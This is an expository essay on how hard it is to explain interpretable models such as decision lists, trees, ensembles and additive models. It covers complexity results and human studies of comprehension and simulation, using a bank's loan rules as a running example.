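The same list shows that why-questions are hard. If the formula can never be true, every input gets class 0, so no feature matters and the only irreducible sufficient set is the empty one. If the formula can be true, the empty set isn't sufficient. A fast method for finding an abductive explanation would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

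The order of the rules does not matter here either, because they all predict 0, so the proof also works for decision sets with a default. The bank's decision set avoids the problem by having rules for both classes. To check whether some facts guarantee approval, a reader only has to see whether those facts contradict every refusal rule.

Replacing a default with explicit rules can make a model much larger, though. Suppose a bank has 20 pairs of tests and refuses anyone who fails both tests in any pair. It needs only 20 refusal rules and a default of approval. Without the default, it would need $2^{20}$ approval rules, over a million, because an applicant can get through each pair by passing either test.

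### When short rules and short answers help

Ordyniak and colleagues ask which features of a model make explanations hard to compute. They treat quantities such as the number of rules, the length of a rule and the size of the explanation as separate parameters, and work out which must be small for a query to become manageable.

The smallest change to an input that flips a decision list's prediction can be found efficiently if the rules are short and the change involves few features. The algorithm picks a rule that predicts the other class and makes the changes that rule requires. If an earlier rule still fires, the algorithm tries each way of breaking it by changing one more feature, and repeats until no earlier rule fires or it has made too many changes. If each rule has at most $a$ conditions and the answer changes at most $k$ features, the running time grows roughly as $a^k$ times the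 square of the list's size. The factor $a^k$ is 9 for three conditions and two changes, but nearly 10 million for five conditions and ten changes.

Why-questions, by contrast, stay hard even when the rules and the explanation are both short. The satisfiability proof shows that with three conditions per rule, it is already hard to check whether the empty set, the shortest possible explanation, is sufficient. But if the list has few rules, both kinds of question become manageable, no matter how many features there are.

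### Combining simple models

Breiman gave random forests an F for interpretability. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) supports that grade for ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. Finding the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction is in P for a single tree but NP-complete for an ensemble of trees. Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, meaning that their values alone guarantee the prediction, is in P for a single tree but coNP-complete for an ensemble. Making the individual trees small doesn't remove the difficulty.

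Using fewer trees does make most of the queries easier to answer. A computer can merge two trees by attaching a copy of the second to every leaf of the first, and repeat this for each further tree. Three trees with ten leaves each give a single tree with at most 1,000 leaves, which is easy to analyse, but a hundred such trees could give $10^{100}$ leaves. For any fixed number of trees, most of the queries are therefore in P, although finding the smallest sufficient reason is still NP-hard, as it is for one tree. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones.

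Finding the smallest change that alters a prediction becomes NP-complete, and checking a sufficient reason becomes coNP-complete, with only two linear models. I find this the most surprising result in the paper, since two short linear models could fit on an index card.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty of explaining an additive model's prediction depends on what values the features can take. To explain a prediction, a computer needs the highest and lowest points of each feature's curve, because these show how far a change in that feature could move the prediction. If each feature has only a few possible values, the computer can try them all, and finding the smallest change that alters the prediction or the smallest sufficient reason for it is in P. If a feature can take a vast range of values and a neural network computes its curve,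 finding the highest and lowest points is hard. It is not hard for smooth curves made from simple polynomials.

Modellers can easily remedy this by sorting ages into a few bands before training. A computer can then answer why and why-not questions quickly, even when neural networks compute the curves. Counting completions remains #P-complete in every setting studied.

### Realistic inputs and probable answers

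Excluding impossible inputs when checking sufficiency seems like an obvious improvement. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) work out the computational complexity of doing this. They add a second model to detect realistic inputs and test explanations only on those.

Explaining the classifier then becomes at least as hard as explaining the detector. If the detector is a neural network, trees and linear models take on the complexity listed for neural networks in the table. This can happen in practice, because recognising a plausible image of a digit can be harder than telling a 0 from a 1. Trees keep their advantage if the detector is also a tree, but linear models lose theirs even with a linear detector, because finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete. The proof uses the problem of choosing numbers that add up to an exact target. One model keeps the total from being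 too low and the other keeps it from being too high, so a valid change has to hit the target exactly.

Probabilistic explanations, which only have to hold for most inputs, may also be harder to find than strict ones. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) puts sufficient and contrastive explanations into one framework, where the task is to find a small set of features whose score reaches a threshold $\delta$. For a sufficient set, the score is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the other features vary. Setting $\delta = 1$ gives the strict definition.

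For thresholds below 1, adding a true fact can make an explanation worse. In the example of the applicant with an income, a debt and a guarantor, suppose all combinations of feature values are equally likely. Then 75% of applicants with an income get approved, but only 50% of those with both an income and a debt do. Dropping features one at a time no longer works reliably, because a set of features can miss the threshold while one of its subsets meets it. Bassan and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that finding an irreducible explanation of this kind is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

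This problem doesn't arise for explanations of the whole model, which are scored by the chance that two random applicants who match on the chosen features get the same decision. Adding a feature never lowers this score. For the loan policy, it is about 81% for income alone and 88% for income and debt. Dropping features one at a time therefore works again, and it takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. However, the result shows the bank which features matter overall and doesn't explain the applicant's own case, which is what she wanted to know about.

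### From hard for a computer to impossible for a person

A model that is hard for a computer to explain is also hard for a person to explain, at least when the person follows a written procedure, because they are doing what a computer does, only more slowly. So if P ≠ NP, no by-hand method can explain every decision list correctly in a polynomial number of steps. This supports a version of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's conjecture about by-hand methods that adds polynomial time as a limit on effort, since the original had no such limit.

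But the proof shows only that difficult lists exist. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and that their notion isn't the definitive one. Complexity classes describe how the work of explaining a model grows with its size, so they don't apply to a single list of four rules. A judge can explain almost any prediction of the Broward list by reading it, even though explaining decision lists is hard in general.

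Computers also do better in practice than the complexity classes suggest. SAT solvers, programs for the satisfiability problem, can often handle large cases. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2023) introduces a formal language for asking questions about trees and uses SAT solvers to answer them. The paper reports answers within seconds for trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features, even for smallest sufficient reasons, the query that is NP-complete for trees. In one example, a tree with 500 leaves classified images of handwritten digits, and the program found that adding one white pixel to an image of a 3 changed the prediction.

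The opposite inference, that a task easy for a computer is easy for a person, is worse. Finding an irreducible answer for a tree is in P, but doing it by hand for the tree with 4,096 leaves and 12 tests on every path could take up to 34 hours. Dropping features one at a time takes 12 checks, and each could involve comparing the applicant with about 2,000 leaves of the other class, at five seconds a comparison. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is also in P for linear models, while for decision trees it is NP-complete. Yet almost anyone would rather explain the bank's three-question tree by hand than a linear model with 10,000 features.

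People may also have shortcuts that the theory leaves out. When a neural network computes a curve in an additive model, finding the curve's exact highest point can be hard for a computer, but a reader with a printed graph can usually see roughly where it is. She might miss a narrow spike, so her answer isn't guaranteed to be right.

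## Comprehensibility as correct use after study

A bank clerk might read the four loan rules and then decide the next fifty applications correctly from memory. Some researchers count that as comprehending the rules, even if she can't say which facts decided a particular case.

### Michie's criteria

In 1988 Donald Michie proposed grading learning systems by what they give to people as well as by how well they predict. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, restate his criteria:

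- Weak: the system predicts better as it gets more data.
- Strong: it also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as rules.
- Ultra-strong: it also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the data.

Most modern systems meet the weak criterion. A program that prints a rule list meets the strong one, even if the list is 160 pages long and nobody can follow it. The ultra-strong criterion differs because it is about people, so an experiment can show that a system doesn't meet it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) concludes that something counts as an explanation only if it explains something to the person who receives it.

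According to Muggleton and colleagues, nobody had documented an attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion in the thirty years since Michie stated it. They attribute this to the lack of an experimentally measurable definition of comprehension.

### A score for comprehension

Their definition copies school comprehension tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. The comprehensibility of a program $P$ for a population $S$, written $C(S,P)$, is the mean accuracy with which people from $S$ can use $P$ to classify new cases "after brief study and without further sight". The new cases come at random from everything the program applies to.

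A matching measure, $C(S,E)$, is the mean accuracy of people who have studied only a set of examples $E$. If a learning algorithm $M$ produces the program $M(E)$ from the same examples, its learning is ultra-strong when

$$C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E).$$

Muggleton and colleagues print this inequality with "≥", which a program that taught people nothing would also satisfy. Michie's wording requires an improvement.

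Suppose the bank tests 60 clerks in three groups of 20 (the scores here are invented). For five minutes, one group studies a dozen past decisions, another studies the four loan rules, and the third studies a 160-page decision tree. The bank then takes the papers away and gives everyone ten new applications. The clerks who saw past decisions get 6.5 right on average, so $C(S,E) = 0.65$. Those who saw the rules average 9, or 0.90, so the program that learned the rules meets the ultra-strong criterion. Those who saw the tree average 5.5, or 0.55, which is worse than the group that saw past decisions, even though the tree contains the correct answer to every case.

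A clerk can get a high raw score without knowing the bank's full rule. The bank refuses five of the eight possible applicants, so if the test draws all eight equally often, a clerk who always answers "refuse" scores 62.5%. A clerk who approves everyone with a steady income scores 87.5%. She is wrong only about applicants with an income, a debt and no guarantor, and she couldn't explain to them why the bank refused them.

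The definition usefully specifies whose understanding it measures. Sokol and Vogt argued that a model can only be too complicated for particular people, and the $S$ in $C(S,P)$ specifies those people. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, cite these definitions to counter the claim that interpretability has no mathematical definition. This gives the definitions slightly too much credit, because $C(S,P)$ is an average test score that nobody can calculate from the program alone.

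Fürnkranz and colleagues turned the definition into a comparison, in which one model is more comprehensible than another if users make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. They note that a model that puts every case in the same class is very easy to apply. A model that rejected every loan application would therefore get the highest score for comprehensibility.

### Family relations and an invented chemistry

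Muggleton and colleagues tested their ideas on logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules about relations between things. The first experiment had 78 participants, all cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken a course in Prolog, a language for writing such programs. Each student saw a family tree and rules that defined a relation called only "p". For instance, p might hold between X and Y if X is the father of Z and Z is the father of Y.

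The four relations were grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. For each relation p, the students answered five questions about whether p held between two people and two about which people it held for. They also had to give p a meaningful name. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the rules, while others saw codes such as "q1".

The main question was whether a helper relation meaning "parent" would make the rules easier to use. Muggleton and colleagues measure a program's length by counting its relation symbols and variables. The definition of great-grandparent has a length of 96 without the helper and 24 with it. But students scored higher with the shorter version only if they saw codes and did the naming last, and even then the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09).

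Ancestor was the hardest relation, although its definition has a length of only 30 without the helper. Calculated from the published figures, the average score was about 4.2 out of 7 for ancestor and 6.2 for great-grandparent. The definition of ancestor refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is an ancestor of Y. Every student met ancestor last, so tiredness may have lowered the scores, but the result is still a problem for using length as a stand-in for comprehensibility.

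The second experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong criterion directly. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about an invented chemistry, so that students couldn't recognise it. A program called Metagol learned four rules for the relation from examples. Of 43 students, 22 studied the examples, tried to work out the rule for themselves, and took a seven-question test. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a similar test. The other 21 did an unrelated task, saw the rules, and took only the later test.

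| Group | What they had seen before the test | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples first | Examples only | 1.76 |
| Examples first | Examples, then rules | 5.24 |
| Rules only | Rules | 4.33 |

Thirteen students in the examples group tried to write down a rule, and one got it right. Muggleton and colleagues left that student out of the scores. The student had full marks on both tests, so the exclusion lowered the unaided average, but only from 2.0 to 1.76.

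Practice could explain part of the rise from 1.76 to 5.24, since the same people took both tests. But the group that saw only the rules had no practice and still scored far above the unaided students. Guessing is harder to rule out. If this test had five yes/no questions, as the family version did, random guessing would have earned 2.5 points on average from those alone. The unaided students scored lower, perhaps because many answered "don't know", so some of the gap may reflect greater confidence in attempting an answer.

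Muggleton and colleagues call this the world's first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The demonstration covers one relation and students trained in logic. The first experiment also departed from their definition. The program appeared on the screen again alongside the first question, so those scores don't purely measure use "without further sight".

### When an explanation makes people play worse

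If a rule can raise people's scores, it might also lower them. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the explanatory effect of a learned theory as

$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C,$$

where $C_{ex}$ is the mean accuracy of people who studied an explanation based on the theory, and $C$ is the accuracy of people who studied only examples. The explanation is beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative.

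The researchers first tried to teach noughts and crosses to British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers. They found no consistent effect, and suspected that the adults already played too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the children. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Every position matches one in noughts and crosses, but the layout hides this.

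A program learned a winning strategy for the first player. The strategy relies on "pairs", meaning two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free.

- To win in one move, take the territory that completes a set of three.
- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that leaves you with one pair, so that once your opponent has blocked it you can play the two-move win.

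Ninety online workers chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine positions with the correct answers, and then chose moves in rotated or flipped versions of the original 15. During training, one of the two groups also saw explanations of the strategy in words and pictures. Ai and colleagues analysed the 58 workers whose initial scores were close to average, 29 in each group.

After training, the group with explanations did better at positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028), but no better at one-move wins. The groups had started level at three-move wins, but the performance of the group with explanations fell (p = 0.005). A student sample was too small to check these results, since the analysis covered nine people, only two of whom had trained without explanations.

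Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with a "cognitive window", which sets two limits on what a helpful rule can be like. The first limit concerns learning. They treat a learner as someone searching through all the rule sets she can imagine. If she builds rules from $m$ templates and $p$ basic relations, with at most $j$ conditions in a rule, the number of possible sets of $n$ rules is about

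$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}.$$

In the Island Game, $m = 4$, $p = 2$ and $j = 2$, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. The two-move strategy has two rules, which gives 1,024 possibilities, while the seven rules of the full three-move strategy give about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues estimate that the online workers could cope with two rules and the students with four. They expect people to learn only parts of a theory that exceeds their limit, and to play worse as a result.

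The other limit concerns the effort of applying a rule, measured by the number of symbols a person has to keep track of at each step. A learned rule can help only if applying it takes less effort than working out the move from the rules of the game. Counting pairs takes less effort for two-move wins because the player doesn't have to imagine each of the opponent's replies. For one-move wins, the learned rule amounts to "make the winning move", so it saves no effort.

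The evidence for this account is thin. Ai and colleagues used the strategies that participants wrote down to estimate how many rules people can handle, then used that estimate to explain the results of the same study. The study had only three levels of difficulty, so many other accounts would fit the results as well. Ai and colleagues also treated the lack of a significant benefit for one-move wins as confirming the limit on effort, but with 58 people, a real benefit could easily have gone undetected.

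The harm matters more than the theory about it. The explanations described a correct strategy in words and pictures, yet people who saw them got worse at the hardest positions. So a bank can't assume that printing more of its model will do no harm.

### Explanations written by language models

For the Island Game, experts wrote templates by hand to turn the learned program into sentences, and each new subject would need new templates. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step with large language models. A rule-learning program learned a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Language models specialised in code described the learned program in plain English, other models condensed the descriptions into explanations, and a panel of models scored the results. The researchers read the best-scoring quarter and chose one explanation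 for each of three lessons. For one lesson, other high-scoring explanations contained a critical error because they ignored the structure of the circuit.

Each circuit has exactly one faulty gate, and a test divides the suspect gates into two groups. A good test divides them evenly. With eight suspect gates, a four-four split yields one bit of information whatever the result, while a one-seven split yields about 0.54 bits on average. Ai and colleagues scored participants on how informative their chosen test was, and rescaled the scores so that the best available test always earned 1.

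After the lessons, participants faced five problems about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy works for all of them. The analysis covered 144 people recruited online:

- 40 learned from practice and feedback alone.
- 62 also read the explanations from the language models.
- 42 instead read short explanations by human experts.

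Ai and colleagues' preregistered tests found no significant difference between the groups on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). According to the paper's subtitle, explanations generated by language models "do not yet suffice" for teaching people this strategy. But the experts' explanations produced no significant benefit either, so the preregistered tests did not show ultra-strong learning with any explanation.

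The researchers found a difference only among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. On circuits, those who read the experts' texts beat both those who only practised and those who read the language models' texts by about one standard deviation. The language models' texts were no better than practice alone (p = 0.75). The result needs repeating because the analysis was exploratory, sorted people by a single problem, and left roughly 20 or fewer people per group.

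By contrast, the panel of models gave explanations from the automated process higher scores than the handwritten templates of earlier studies, including the Island Game templates that had helped people with two-move wins. It marked the templates down for lacking context and depth. Ai and colleagues suspect that this extra material got in the way, since the experts had kept to the core decision rule while the language models wrote at length. They didn't vary length on its own, so this remains a guess.

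The explanations came from early 2025 models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models may well write better ones. Finding out would require testing people again, because a high rating from a language model evidently doesn't guarantee that readers learn anything.

### Using a rule and giving its reasons

A person can pass Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's test but fail the test of use, or vice versa. Readers can look at the model in the first test while they identify which features were decisive for one prediction, but they have to make predictions without it in the test of use.

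A clerk who has memorised the loan tree can apply it correctly in every case and still fail to explain why it gave a particular decision, by reciting the whole path, including tests that were unnecessary for that decision.

The 2018 experiment with family relations provides some evidence of this kind. Students who misnamed the grandparent relation still averaged 5.04 out of 7, compared with 6.56 for those who named it correctly. For great-grandparent, the averages were 5.78 and 6.76. Naming a relation takes more than following the rules, though it isn't the same as picking out decisive features. Students who misnamed the ancestor relation averaged only 3.08, so applying that definition without recognizing the relation was much harder.

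(The grandfather relation is less informative. The printed version with the helper defines a parent of somebody's father, which includes grandmothers and leaves out mothers' fathers. If students saw it in that form, some of the 46 "wrong" names may have been right.)

The Island Game comes closer to a direct comparison, because Ai and colleagues asked some participants to describe the strategy behind moves they had made. A good description had to be unambiguous and mention every concept in the learned rule in the right order. For three-move wins, none of the 86 descriptions met this standard, although the published accuracies imply that 49 of the 86 moves were correct. Some of the correct moves were probably lucky. However, the researchers prioritized asking about wrong and hesitant moves, so participants probably played better overall than this sample suggests.

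Conversely, two of the nine good descriptions of two-move wins from students who had seen explanations accompanied wrong moves. These numbers are tiny, but it isn't surprising that people can state a strategy and then misapply it. Forgetting can have the same effect. A reader with the tic-tac-toe tree in front of her could find the irreducible answer for a board and forget the tree within minutes.

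In principle, someone with either ability can use it to gain the other. Someone who can apply a rule to every possible case can find the decisive features by mentally varying the case, and someone who collects irreducible answers for enough cases has a decision set that she can use to make predictions. With many features, both methods take far too long, so in practice someone can be good at one task and very bad at the other.

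Neither test measures whether a person has any reason to believe the model. Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe an expert who understands what a rule means and how to apply it to new cases, but can't see why it should work based on what she knows about the subject. They call such a model explainable but not yet explained.

A score based on correct use also depends on things other than the model. "Brief study" has no fixed length, and a clerk with a poor memory will lower the score of a clear sheet of rules. Wording matters too, since Muggleton and colleagues found that students understood programs better with "father" and "mother" than with codes, although the logic was the same. The score depends as well on who is tested. In a pilot study, 13 of 16 computer scientists at Imperial College London answered every question correctly.

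A low $C(S,P)$ could therefore mean that the model is hard to understand, that somebody explained it badly, or that people had too little time to study it. Researchers can still compare two models fairly if they hold the readers, the study time and the quality of teaching constant, though the last is difficult when the models need different explanations. Memory is easier to deal with. Most clerks keep the rules on their desks, so a test of whether they can use the rules could let them consult the sheet.

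## Tests that put questions about a model to people

A clerk who can look at the bank's rules while she answers doesn't need to memorize them, but her score still depends on the questions. She can decide one application by going through the rules once. Saying what the applicant could have done differently also requires her to consider hypothetical applications.

### Five kinds of question

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers judged interpretability by the standard "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher might declare rule lists interpretable and then write an algorithm that finds good ones, without showing any to a reader.

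Doshi-Velez and Kim described three better ways to evaluate interpretability. The most direct is to watch experts do their real job with the model, such as doctors making diagnoses. This is slow and expensive, so a researcher can instead give ordinary people a simpler task that keeps the essence of the job. The cheapest way involves no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as sparsity. They think this makes most sense after experiments with people have validated the stand-in.

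For the simpler tasks, they suggested asking people to choose the better of two explanations or to simulate the model. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation, which can be the model itself, and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change to get a different one.

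Later experiments added other tasks. This table applies five of them to the bank's loan tree and an applicant with an income, a debt and no guarantor.

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | What does the bank decide? | Refuse |
| Predict the effect of a change | What if she finds a guarantor? | The bank approves |
| Find a change | What could she change to get the loan? | Pay off the debt or find a guarantor |
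| Verify an answer or a statement | Does the bank refuse everyone who has a debt? | No |
| Compare two models | Do the tree and the decision list treat everyone alike? | Yes |

A reader can predict an output, or check somebody else's prediction for one applicant, with one pass through the tree. Finding a change to the input that would alter the output requires a search. Comparing two models or checking a statement about all applicants can require a pass for every possible applicant, unless the reader sees a shortcut.

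Researchers use the term "counterfactual simulation" for two of these tasks: finding a change, and answering what-if questions, in which one feature changes and the person says what happens to the output. Doshi-Velez and Kim used it mainly for the first. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses it for the second, as does *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which tests explanations from language models. The double meaning may explain why *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) says that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had measured counterfactual simulation for machine-learning models, although two experiments had asked people what-if questions the year before.

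### Which type of model people find easiest

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared three formats by questioning business students who had never used any of them. The students classified cases and judged whether a statement was consistent with a model and whether two models were equivalent. Huysmans and colleagues recorded the students' accuracy, response time and confidence. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) report that the 2011 results favoured decision tables in which exactly one entry fits each case.

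The eight-row table of loan decisions is a table of this kind, and merging rows that agree makes it shorter:

| Steady income | Outstanding debt | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | any | any | refuse |
| yes | no | any | approve |
| yes | yes | no | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | approve |

These four rows are the four paths of the loan tree. Since the content is the same, the layout must be the reason if people handle the table better. The students' inexperience may also have contributed to the result, because most people have read a table before but may need practice with a tree diagram.

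In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They recruited 1,000 people online and gave each person all three models. They trained the models on artificial data, so background knowledge was no help. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the other two models, they filled in worksheets that led them through the multiplications and additions.

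In a study by Slack and colleagues, participants worked out each model's yes/no output for one input. Then one number in the input changed slightly, and they had to give the new output. The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Someone guessing would have a 50% chance of getting either question right and a 25% chance of getting both right.

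| Model | Output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People answered both questions significantly better for trees than for the other two models. Their answers about logistic regression were better than those about the neural network only on the what-if question, where their answers about the network were no better than guesses. Slack and colleagues conclude that trees and logistic regression are "locally interpretable" and that neural networks aren't.

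That conclusion requires only that people beat chance on both questions, which is a low standard. More than a third of participants got at least one of two questions about a tree wrong, and more than half did for logistic regression. The comparison also doesn't separate the models from how they were presented, since following a flow chart is a different task from filling in a worksheet.

In a newer experiment, *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) found that neither rules nor weights were better overall. They trained small neural networks to predict wine quality and whether mushrooms are edible, using six features for each task. They then imitated each network with a short decision tree and with a linear model. After a tutorial, 340 people recruited online saw the tree, the linear model's weights, or sometimes one and sometimes the other. Each person predicted the network's output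 40 times, then tried 40 times to flip it by changing one feature. The explanation was on screen in some trials and hidden in others.

For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted the network's output correctly 79% of the time, compared with 66% for people who could see the weights. For wines, people who had seen the weights predicted more accurately once the explanation was hidden, by 72% to 64%. People given the weights were also better at finding a change for wines, by 44% to 27%, but neither format had a significant advantage on that task for mushrooms. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree worked better for mushrooms because the relationships in those data were less linear and the tree had two fewer leaves.

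The figures for finding a change depend on how closely the tree imitates the network, as well as on how well people read the tree. Participants saw the imitation but had to flip the network's output. The imitations agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown, but a participant could still move a feature past a threshold in the tree without changing the network's output. When Rawshan and colleagues simulated participants on a computer, bigger changes succeeded more often, which suggests that the imitations put some thresholds in the wrong place. Rudin objects to this sort of mismatch in explanations of black boxes.

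The ranking of formats seems to depend on the data, the question and whether the reader can still see the model. Trees did better in the 2019 experiment, which is good evidence about flow charts and worksheets but doesn't justify ranking every tree above every linear model.

### Whether size predicts difficulty

Researchers who can't run an experiment usually judge comprehensibility by counting parts of the model, such as leaves or rules. Piltaver and colleagues tested which of these counts matter for decision trees. They collected answers to 98 questions from 69 respondents, including both data-mining novices and experts. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and 2 to 4 branches at each split.

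*Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier version of the survey, in which the trees sorted animals into mammals, birds, fish and four other classes. Respondents classified animals, said what would have to change for an animal to be put in another class, checked statements about a class, and looked for properties that were unusual in a class. They also rated trees and compared them in pairs.

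Difficulty depended most on "question depth", the depth of the deepest leaf that a respondent needs in order to answer. In the loan tree, a question about an applicant without an income has depth 1, and a question about an applicant with an income, a debt and a guarantor has depth 3, although the tree is the same size in both cases. This supports Lipton's point that the length of one path and the total number of tests matter for different purposes.

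Piltaver and colleagues therefore propose measuring a tree by a weighted sum of the depths of its leaves. If each leaf counts in proportion to the applicants it covers, the loan tree scores

$$\tfrac{4}{8}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{2}{8}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{8}\cdot 3 = 1.75.$$

A tree can then have many leaves and still score well, as long as most cases leave it early.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) provide the most detailed evidence on decision sets in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They invented aliens whose tastes in food, or reactions to medicines, followed a few rules. For example, an alien might want grains or vegetables when it is snowing and the alien is sleepy. Participants predicted what would suit an alien, checked whether a given recommendation was correct, or said whether its correctness would change if the circumstances did. The rules stayed on the screen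 throughout.

Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one thing at a time. They recruited 900 people for six experiments, three about food and three about medicine. The table shows how many seconds each kind of complexity added to the time people took to answer correctly, with the lower and higher of the estimates for food and medicine.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds |
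|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out each time | 7.9 to 13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 to 1.9 (not significant) |

A "new concept" is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. Going from two lines to ten cost people 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five cost them about 24. (The effects of length were significant for only one of the subjects, and the paper's text and tables disagree about which.)

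Shortening a model by naming its parts doesn't reliably make it easier to use. Lage and colleagues were surprised to find that defining a concept once and then using its name slowed readers down, perhaps because they had to look in two places. Muggleton and colleagues got a similarly disappointing result when they shortened the definition of "great-grandparent" by adding a helper relation for "parent".

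None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. The analysis also excluded most of the people who might have made mistakes. It kept only 367 of the 900 recruits, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. Some of those were rushing to get paid, but others may have found even the practice rules too hard.

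Slack and colleagues tried a measure that applies to any type of model. They counted the operations that a computer performs to get the output for one input. A tree needs three operations for each test on the path and two more at the leaf, so a path with $d$ tests costs

$$3d + 2$$

operations. Their example has one path of 5 tests, which costs 17 operations, and another of 10 tests, which costs 32. Participants took longer as the count rose. They also made more mistakes with trees, but the other two models showed no clear trend in accuracy. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on one.

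By this measure, the 160-page tree is fairly easy, since a path of 12 tests takes only 38 operations. That is reasonable if someone only wants to predict an output. But the count leaves out the other leaves a person might have to search to find out which of the 12 facts mattered.

The remaining evidence on size is mixed. Rawshan and colleagues found no significant effect when they deepened the tree from two levels to three or doubled the number of weights from three to six. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in experiments on house prices, found longer models harder to simulate. Slack and colleagues also mention a 2018 study that optimised trees with people in the loop and found that the best measure of size differed between datasets.

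Size therefore looks like a reasonable guide to how long people will take to answer a question, at least among small models, but a worse guide to whether they will answer correctly. Researchers who use size also have to choose what to count, and the evidence favours counting what a reader must go through to answer the question. For a why-question, that can be far more than the path to one leaf.

### Predicting an output and changing it

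People tend to do worse when a question goes beyond the case in front of them. In the experiments that varied the length of the rules, Lage and colleagues found that people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer what-if questions than to make predictions. The odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high, even though the what-if questions had only two possible answers and the predictions had more.

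Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, found something similar with rules that choose a restaurant for five friends. One rule adds up everyone's ratings, another picks the restaurant whose lowest rating is highest, and the third counts the ratings above 3. These are simple procedures rather than classifiers learned from data, but participants answered the same kinds of questions. Each of the 271 participants saw examples of one rule being applied and then answered six questions. A third got no explanation of the rule, a third got one in words, and the rest got words and a chart.

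| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Spot a wrong recommendation | 82–91% | 37–40 seconds |
| Predict the recommendation | 73–81% | 48–59 seconds |
| Pick a change that alters the recommendation | 52–54% | 112–114 seconds |

The ranges cover the three kinds of explanation, which made no significant difference to understanding. Picking a change took about twice as long as predicting, and Waterschoot and colleagues suspect that participants had to run the rule several times in a row. (Spotting errors looks easiest partly because there were only two answers to choose from, against four or more for the other tasks.)

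Slack and colleagues got the opposite result for time. Their participants answered the what-if question much faster than the first question, and for trees they were equally accurate on both. But the screen still showed the calculations from the first question, and the worksheet had no blanks for doing them again. Participants were probably faster because they could start from their old result and judge whether the small change was enough to matter.

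Finding a change that flips the output can still be hard, because the reader has to decide where to look. Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud as they worked. To predict an output from a tree, the students followed the path from the top, much as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev assume. To flip the output, some changed the feature in the first test, some changed the feature in the last, and some repeated a change they had used before.

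These shortcuts often work, but they can fail even on the loan tree. An applicant with no income, a debt and no guarantor is refused. To be approved, she needs an income and one other change, because with an income alone the tree would go on to test her debt and her guarantor, and refuse her again. But her path contains only the income test, so a reader would naturally say that she just needs an income.

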